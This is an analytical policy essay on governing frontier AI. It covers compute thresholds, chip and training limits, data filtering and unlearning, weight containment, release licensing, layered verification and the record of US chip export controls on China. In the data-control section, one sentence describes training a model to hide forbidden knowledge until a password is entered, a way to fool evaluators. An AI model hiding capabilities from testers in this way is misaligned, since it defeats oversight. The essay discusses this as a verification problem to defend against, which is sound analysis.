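In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker concludes that compute thresholds like those governments had adopted were short-sighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. Small models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, further training and techniques applied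 at inference can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute.

Hooker also objected to the priorities behind the thresholds. No model in use at the time had reached the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI. She took this to mean that the rule was aimed at unknown future dangers and neglected the harm that existing models were already doing. She recommended that governments that do use thresholds adjust them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

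Heim and Koessler had argued for thresholds two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not determine on its own what a developer has to do. They defend it as a first filter because it is related to capability and easy to quantify, developers know roughly how much a run will need before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure. They think a model above the threshold should get closer scrutiny, such as tests of its abilities, and the results should guide any restrictions.

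The two positions overlap, since Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures. Their defence of thresholds suits an agreement that uses compute to decide which training runs developers have to declare or get a licence for. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing. The defence is much weaker for a ban, because a ban has no later stage at which anyone can correct the mistake.

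Hooker's objection is therefore most serious for the outright prohibitions in the proposed treaties. The MIRI researchers' cautious ceiling would err mostly by banning something safe, but only while it stays low relative to what current methods can do.

Whether to raise or lower a threshold also depends on its purpose. A government that wants to examine only the few most advanced models has to raise its threshold as training runs grow, or it will soon be examining dozens of ordinary ones. A treaty meant to prevent anyone from developing a particular capability has to lower its threshold as methods improve.

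### What it costs to keep a limit effective

To offset better methods completely, the parties would have to lower the ceiling as fast as efficiency rises. With a 3x rise each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ after two years. With a 10x rise, it would have to fall to 10²², the level at which the MIRI draft currently begins to require reports. EngGPT2, the model that cost about €500,000 to train, would become forbidden after about 31 months at 3x, or 15 months at 10x.

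The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. If it started at 16 H100s, it would reach a single H100 after two and a half years at 3x a year, or after 14 months at 10x a year. Officials would then have to register individual chips held by small companies and university departments, long after those chips had left the concentrated supply chain. *The Closing Window* says compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

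Revising the ceiling regularly would at least let the parties respond to evidence, but only after the progress had happened. With revisions every six months, a permitted run would become 1.7 times as effective between revisions if methods improved 3x a year, 3.2 times at 10x and almost eight times at 60x. The parties could set each ceiling low enough to allow for this, but that would ban more harmless work.

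They would also need to notice when progress sped up. Ho and colleagues tested their capability scale on simulated data and found that it could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations in which nothing had changed, so Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. A government that stood to lose from a tighter limit could always dismiss the latest alarm as false.

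Because of these difficulties, the MIRI researchers want to slow the improvement in methods itself. Their draft prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on distributed training. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. It classes the spread of chips as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a restriction on research would have to come before the discoveries it was meant to prevent.

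An agreement that began with a limit on training would then also govern research, a second part of the value chain. Research is much harder to observe because it has no visible sign comparable to a data centre's cooling towers. The draft relies on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and regularly asking them about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier today, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states might be as unwilling to open classified research programmes to inspectors as they are to open military data centres.

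Research restrictions would also affect people who never train a large model. The MIRI researchers want to keep the restrictions narrow, but a technique that lets developers train a medical model with less computing power may do the same for a general one. Officials would have to decide which work was too dangerous to pursue, often before anyone knew what it would lead to.

These controls depend on humans doing the research. If AI systems could do it, interviewing scientists would reveal much less. Inspectors would have to monitor what those systems were computing, so the agreement would have to govern inference as well.

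## What do limits on chips and training leave ungoverned?

Even if limits on chips and training worked perfectly and the parties always set them at the right level, people could still misuse any model below the limit. They could also run models whose weights are already public, and armies could put small models into weapons. The limits do little about these uses because they take effect before anyone knows who will use a model, or what for.

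### The same skill for every user

The two hackers in Harack and colleagues' example, a professional tester and a criminal, need the same skill from a model. Under a rule about training, either both get it or neither does. The company that runs the model can try to tell them apart by asking customers who they are, checking whether they own the network in question, and looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

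A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to distinguish harmful uses of a model from legitimate ones. US officials worried that users could get around the safeguards in Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Defenders make the same request every day. If the company's account is right, no rule about training could have stopped the attackers without also stopping the defenders.

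Developers might be able to train models to follow some rules about use. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Even a model that followed such rules usually couldn't verify who was using it.

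### Public weights and small devices

Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a limit on chips still affects what people can do with them, because running a large model takes a lot of memory. At one byte per weight, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4 needs 1.6 terabytes, or the memory of 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it needs 10, plus some memory for the text it is processing. That could still fit within the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, so someone could legally run a compressed copy without any inspector knowing.

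Running many copies is harder. A thousand would need about 10,000 H100s, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a data centre that large. A chip limit therefore helps somewhat against a state that wants to run a huge number of AI agents on public weights, but it does almost nothing to stop a criminal who needs only one agent.

AI in weapons and mobile devices falls outside the limits more completely, because its models are often small. Training a model with 100 million weights to recognise targets, using 100 billion tokens of data, takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the lowest reporting threshold in any of the proposed treaties. A single H100 could do that in about 42 hours. The finished model might run on a chip inside a drone, far from any data centre.

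An agreement on such devices would need checks at other points. One organisation develops and tests the model, another may install it in a device, and a third may use the device. Inspectors from both sides could examine the device in a shared facility before it entered service, but its owner could change the software afterwards. States have historically been somewhat more reluctant to accept detailed checks on how they use weapons than to limit what they build in peacetime. Counting chips cannot show whether a state is keeping a promise that is only about use, such as the understanding between the United States and China that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

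### Could the parties control what models learn?

If limits on compute are too crude, the parties could try to control training data instead. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that policymakers concentrate on large models and neglect the data, even though a relatively small model can match a much larger one if its training data is specific enough. This argument applies to systems like the target-recognition model above.

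Control of data could mean that developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, or that they train on everything and then make the model "unlearn" the dangerous parts.

The evidence for leaving dangerous material out of training data is fairly good, at least in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and filtered text about biological threats out of the data for some of them. The filtered models lost none of the unrelated abilities they tested. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the same kind of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

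But that attack used very little computing power. Fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than nine hours on one H100. Collecting the text would probably be harder for an attacker than paying for the computation. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur who downloads a model, but a state with its own biologists could restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information given in a prompt, for instance by a search tool.

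Unlearning looks weaker. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the remaining facts, which could not be guessed from the ones used in retraining. The models recovered 88 percent of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

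Both methods assume that dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge, which is not true for some of the most worrying abilities. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces would damage its legitimate uses. Filtering probably works best for biological weapons, because much of the relevant literature is specialised. It is much less suited to hacking, because a model that can write and repair software already knows most of what it needs to find flaws in it.

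Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance. A proof of training could show what data a developer used, but only if inspectors, or a system they trusted, could examine that data. A less intrusive option is to test the finished model for knowledge it could have learned only from forbidden data. But a dishonest developer could pass this test by training the model to hide that knowledge until someone enters a password.

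### Keeping every copy in a known place

Another proposal is to let developers train capable models but control every copy of the weights. Inspectors could then monitor how people use each model, and nobody could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning a private copy. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring all copies of a deployed model critical for many purposes. They think a promising way to do this is to secure data centres so well that the weights cannot leave, and watch those data centres closely.

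Weights are much larger than the answers a model gives, which makes them easier to contain. Copying 1.6 terabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes less than four hours. If the operator limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 18 days. The model could still send its users about 250,000 tokens per second, though a busy commercial service might need more. The limit only slows a thief, so guards would have to notice the theft while it was happening.

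Model weights stay contained only if every site that holds them keeps them secure every year. If a company runs a model at 20 data centres, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent in the first year and 63 percent over five years. After the first leak, anyone with a copy can make more. Failures of chip controls are more limited, because a state that smuggles in a thousand chips cannot copy them.

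In an agreement between states, deliberate copying by the party that holds the weights may be a bigger problem than theft. Other states would have to trust seals and monitoring equipment inside that party's buildings. Even perfect containment of the weights wouldn't stop a rival from training its own model on the contained model's answers.

Controlling weights is a more convincing approach when combined with controlling chips. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if it kept its lead through strong chip export controls and very strong security for model weights. It could then govern frontier AI through domestic law. This strategy of denial depends on both controls holding.

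### Chips and browsers that accept only approved models

An agreement could control the hardware that runs a model's weights instead of guarding the weights themselves. Before running a model, a chip would calculate the model's digital fingerprint and check it against an approved list. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so a stolen model with its safeguards removed would not run. Such a rule would be easier for governments to enforce because only a few companies make suitable chips.

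Parts of this technology exist. Some Nvidia chips support trusted execution environments, which are protected areas that run only code the parties have agreed on and keep each side's secrets hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart explain that such an environment could show that a company had deployed the model that evaluators tested, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They also list inference-only chips among the technologies that engineers would have to start developing early.

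The proposal assumes that restricted chips will replace unrestricted ones. Even if every new chip had the check, a small group could still run one dangerous model on older chips.

Approval would also be weak evidence that a model is safe. A fingerprint only identifies the model, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage. An approved model may behave quite differently when someone gives it new instructions or connects it to new tools. And because each fine-tuned version has its own fingerprint, the approving body would have to either examine many harmless variants or forbid fine-tuning.

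Browser certificates would work in a similar way at the user's end. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks that a recognised authority has confirmed the site's identity and displays a warning if the check fails. A browser could also check whether an AI service has a certificate showing that its model passed certain tests. The success of secure websites shows that a few browser makers can change the behaviour of millions of site owners.

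A valid web certificate doesn't show that a service is safe. It proves only that the browser has reached the right address, so a fraudulent shop can have one. An AI service could also present a certificate for one model and answer with another. Preventing this would require trusted hardware to confirm which model was running, so the certificates would depend on the chips. Browser checks would also miss the many programs that reach AI models without a browser, and anyone who runs a model at home. The most serious weakness is that certificates protect users who want a safe tool, but the people an agreement most needs to restrain may want a dangerous one.

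Certificates might be more useful if they were required where people obtain models. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that authorised auditors test every model for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could then host a foreign open model only if it had passed. This would make uncertified models harder to find but would not affect copies that people already have.

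### Deciding which models companies may release

A government can also intervene when a company releases a finished model. The United States began doing so in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models (models whose developers keep the weights private). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the control did not apply to open-weight models or to closed models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, and a rule that took effect in November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

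President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, asked agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models the framework covers. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The section on the framework expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

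Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different power to require Anthropic, by letter, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a closely related model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

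Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A few days later, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

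MacCarthy calls this practice a "de-facto licensing regime". The label goes further than the text of the order, but it describes the pressure on companies fairly well. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary path. But the government has formally required a licence from only one company, for about two and a half weeks.

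The legal basis for controlling remote access is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. The letter to Anthropic treated access to a model as an export anyway, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued. Congress is also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now.

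The letter worked much faster than a limit on chips, which may take years to affect what people can use. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and disabled the models that evening. But the letter was at least as blunt as an upstream rule. A downstream control is only as precise as the operator's knowledge of its users, and the government cut off what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people to keep two models away from foreign intelligence services.

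Release licensing also works only while the company has the only copies of the model. The same letter would have achieved almost nothing if the developer had already published its weights. A release licence also doesn't restrict what the developer or its government does with the model before release, and a rival state may worry more about that than about the release itself.

So far, American testing of AI models has been a national measure that other states cannot check. The government finished its testing framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential, and companies don't have to say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An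 international version would need common tests, and each side would have to let the other confirm the results. Confirming the results would be impossible if American companies may not show their models to foreign testers.

MacCarthy argues that China is moving towards similar controls, with its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. If so, both governments may soon have the domestic powers that a joint system would need. He also thinks the shutdown has made other countries less willing to give up Chinese models, because it showed that American ones can become unavailable overnight.

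### One strict check or several looser ones?

Each of these controls has a serious gap, so an obvious response is to combine them. The combination may work better than one strict control, depending on whether the controls fail separately or together.

Suppose the choice is between one strict check that catches 95 percent of breaches and three looser checks that each catch 60 percent. If the three are independent, a breach escapes all of them with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so together they catch 93.6 percent, nearly as many as the strict check. A fourth similar, independent check would raise the figure to 97.4 percent. But if all three miss the same breaches, together they catch only 60 percent.

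The comparison changes if a check might have a flaw that only the violator knows about. A state with good engineers will look for a way around the check and break the rules once it has found one. Suppose each check has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it useless. The strict check then catches 85.5 percent of breaches on average. If the flaws are independent, the three looser checks together catch 90.3 percent, because the violator would have to get around all three. The looser checks catch more than the strict one once the chance of a hidden flaw exceeds about 2 percent, which seems a very optimistic figure for verification technology that nobody has tested against a hostile state.

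More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, three independent checks have a 14 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A false alarm between suspicious rivals could destroy the agreement. The parties could agree to act only when two of the three checks flag a breach, which would cut the false alarm rate to 0.7 percent but reduce the share of breaches caught to 65 percent. Each additional check may also expose more of a state's secrets.

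These calculations apply only to checks on the same breach. If a violator can either train a dangerous model or steal one, a second check on training does not prevent theft. One strict control is therefore the better choice when every route to the danger passes through it and the parties have good reason to trust it. A limit on new chips comes close to meeting these conditions for large training runs, at least today. No single control comes close to meeting them for the misuse of existing models, because people can get those models in so many ways.

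### Six layers and what they share

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a layered system for checking rules about AI development and deployment that uses thousands of advanced chips. It has six layers, which they describe as largely independent:

- The first is a set of security features built into the AI chips.
- The second and third use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips.
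- The other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

Separate devices are useful because they don't require inspectors to trust the chip. If a state learned to falsify a chip's reports, a device that recorded traffic on the network cables or measured the chip's electricity use might still reveal the deception. People can report things that no sensor detects, such as an order to move staff to a secret project. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, noting that these have strong precedents and can verify many kinds of claims.

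However, the first three layers monitor only the chips that inspectors know about. If a state trains a model on undeclared chips, all three fail, however well each works. One design flaw could also affect the built-in features on every chip of the same type. The two kinds of external device would fail together if they came from the same compromised factory or sent their data to the same compromised computer.

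The personnel layers may also fail together. A government that keeps a secret project small and watches its staff closely can both discourage whistleblowers and coach people for interviews. The table shows how much failing together matters if each layer catches 60 percent of the breaches it can observe. That figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

| Situation | Breaches caught |
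|---|---|
| All six layers are independent | 99.6% |
| The three hardware layers miss the same breaches, and the personnel layers are independent | 97.4% |
| The hardware layers miss the same breaches, and so do the personnel layers | 84% |
| The breach uses undeclared chips, and the personnel layers are independent | 93.6% |
| The breach uses undeclared chips, and the personnel layers miss the same breaches | 60% |

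Six layers can therefore provide no more protection than one. To avoid the last two rows of the table, the parties would have to track chips from the factory and search for old ones, so the layered system would still depend on controlling hardware. Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attack. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they need people who are able and willing to talk, and a state that plans to cheat will choose staff who are unlikely to do so.

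## What have the chip export controls shown?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, away from China. No other policy has come as close to strict control of a single stage of the AI value chain, so the controls are the closest thing to a real test of that approach, though an imperfect one. The United States imposed the controls without China's agreement, so China has no duty to stop its own companies from evading them, and nobody can inspect Chinese data centres to see how many chips got through. The United States has also changed the rules so often that no version has been in place long enough to show its full effect.

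### Four years of changing rules

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Whether a chip was controlled depended partly on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. A year after the first rules, BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing speed per unit of area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from rerouting chips. Nvidia then designed another weaker chip, the H20. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that roughly a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Huawei, China's leading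 designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 that year.

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and weakening its domestic chip industry.

The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system, with exemptions for certain allies and for small orders. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and took eighteen months to issue a replacement. Another rule, in force from September 2025, extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted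 companies. BIS suspended it for a year that November after trade talks with China (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

Washington then loosened the controls on chips themselves. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case. The conditions included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a limit on shipments to China and Macau of half the quantity that went to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year. An H200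 has the same rated computing speed as an H100, so a million of them would have nearly doubled the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in Chinese hands at the end of 2025.

Far fewer arrived, largely because Beijing kept them out. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, where the government was encouraging companies to use domestic processors. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason and had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter.

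### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one abroad. From October 2023 exporters needed a licence to send chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres spread quickly through South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

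BIS addressed this on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later, makes three main changes. (Following an executive order, the text says "super intelligence" wherever it means AI.)

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
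- They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file reports.
- Chip factories abroad have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of rated computing speed. According to the National Law Review article, 758 H100s would exceed this threshold. At the training speed assumed earlier, 757 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year, and could match the training run of DeepSeek-V3 in less than four months. The limit is therefore strict for a company trying to lead the field, but would not prevent the training runs that the most cautious treaty proposals would ban. BIS adds together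 the capacity of linked data centres, even if the links are only digital, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings.

A facility with 758 H100s needs less than one megawatt, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The rule relies on paperwork instead. A chip seller has to collect the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns those customers. If the data centre will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips will serve a forbidden customer, unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

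The rule also has gaps. Its text does not cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. The same chips can train a language model, so to apply that exemption, a data centre operator has to know what its customers are computing as well as who they are.

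Even what the law prohibited before the new rule is in dispute. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a shift from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

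### How much compute did China get anyway?

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time, while the five largest American cloud companies owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The fall in China's share is consistent with the controls having worked, but it might have happened without them because American companies were spending so much on data centres.

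The 5 percent figure excludes smuggled chips, which researchers have tried to count in several ways. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and single-card listings about 400. That implied a total of around 100,000 H100s by December 2024, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

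Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) instead started from indictments and investigative reporting, which indicated that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of chips had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate was 660,000, or roughly a third of all China's compute. The lower end would mean that investigators and journalists had found almost all of the diverted or missing chips.

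Trade statistics provide a partial check on one smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at the MIRI researchers' price of about $31,000 each. Smuggled chips probably cost more than that, and the two countries' figures could differ for reasons other than smuggling. Still, the gap is easily large enough to be consistent with Epoch AI's broader estimate.

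Much less is known about rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through the cloud. Its main conclusion is that the true figure is unknown, because cloud companies do not publish it or, as far as its author knows, share it with the US government.

ChinaTalk based its total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China on the compute the country's AI companies would need for their known work. Another of its analysts added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign cloud access, and got about 2.7 million. The analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but they acknowledge that both could be wrong by similar amounts. If Epoch AI is right about owned and smuggled chips, the lower total leaves about 0.9 million rented chips, near the bottom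 of the range for cloud use. Including smuggled and rented chips reduces the five American companies' lead over China from 13 times to about 5 times.

Renting may have become more important since then. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is at least four times as much as a year of licensed sales to China at the last quarter's rate. However, some of the lost sales would be to customers with no link to China, because the rule also restricts exports to all customers in five countries. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other buyers are waiting for its newest chips.

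### Can Chinese factories fill the gap?

For now, China can replace only a little of what the controls deny it. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Hudson Institute also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of American production. In rated computing speed, that equals about 210,000 to 550,000 H100s.

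These figures come from supporters of strict controls, who have a reason to stress China's weakness. But the Hudson Institute adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about limited access to compute, and they have less reason to exaggerate how far behind they are.

Memory probably limits Huawei's output more than processors do. China seems able to make processors in fairly large numbers, but it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory to turn them all into finished AI chips. If so, the December 2024 controls on this memory targeted a chokepoint. Output could still grow a lot in 2027 and 2028 if the Chinese memory maker CXMT learns to produce this memory at scale.

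The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more computing power than all the chips Huawei was likely to produce in 2026. Beijing was willing to go without them, at least for a time, to protect its own chip industry, which implies that it did not think compute was all that mattered.

### How far behind are the models?

The gap between Chinese models and the frontier is small. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open models, many of them Chinese, about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found two Chinese models four to seven months behind, but it tested them only on cyber tasks.

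On Cunningham and colleagues' capability scale, cutting training compute tenfold sets progress back by a little under a year. A lag of four to seven months therefore corresponds roughly to having two to four times less compute for each training run, assuming Chinese developers use equally good methods. China as a whole has between 5 and 13 times less compute than the American cloud companies, so its models are better than one would expect from its stock of chips.

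There are at least four explanations. Chinese companies may put a larger share of their chips into a few training runs, leaving fewer for customers and experiments. They may have better methods. They may train on the outputs of American models, through the distillation discussed earlier. Or they may have more smuggled and rented chips than anyone has counted. Only better methods would show that compute had become less important, and uncounted chips would suggest the opposite.

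### Leaky controls or the wrong target?

On one reading of this evidence, the controls cut China's compute and would have cut it much more if the government had enforced them. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, took this view when he welcomed the November rule. In the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he referred to "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years".

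The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre operator, supports him. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company had passed Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, but the department did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted to act for months. Business Today reports that President Trump had by then ordered action against suspected chip diversion three times in a year, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly opposed the efforts.

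Lax enforcement was only part of what went wrong. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the controls, so nobody had to smuggle it. Renting chips in Malaysia also appeared to be legal for three years, based on the government's published advice. More customs officers would not have stopped either, so the first reading is more convincing if it includes flaws in how officials wrote the rules as well as in how they enforced them.

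The other reading is that better enforcement would not have helped much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the policy rests on a "hardware-centric approach" that no longer fits the technology. It gives three reasons. Demand for AI chips is so strong that smuggling is profitable. Developers can improve models through better algorithms, model design and inference, without using much more compute. And countries now compete over how widely and effectively people use AI, where small, specialised models can be as valuable as large ones.

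The first reason concerns enforcement, so it is compatible with either reading. The second is the important one, and Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite the controls. This shows that the controls were insufficient. It is weaker evidence that compute no longer matters, because DeepSeek trained V3 on a large number of H800s, which are good chips that the 2022 rules allowed, though the links between them are slower. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

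The third reason is correct about small models that run on phones and other devices. But serving a large model to millions of people requires many chips, so a chip shortage also slows the spread of AI.

Chatham House instead proposes three layers of governance. Governments would set compute thresholds for training, control who can send which queries to a model and at what scale, and verify who uses advanced systems through the cloud. Evading all three would be harder than evading one. But two of the layers work only if governments know who is using large numbers of chips, so the proposal adds to hardware control more than it replaces it. The November rule is an attempt at something close to the cloud verification layer.

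Better data could eventually separate the two readings.

| Observation | If leaks were the problem | If the technology has outgrown the controls |
|---|---|---|
| The models' lag, once less compute gets through | Grows over the next year or two | Hardly changes |
| Chips used to train the best Chinese models | Many smuggled or rented Nvidia chips | Few chips, or mostly Chinese ones |
| Chinese and American models trained with equal compute | About equally capable | The Chinese models are clearly better |
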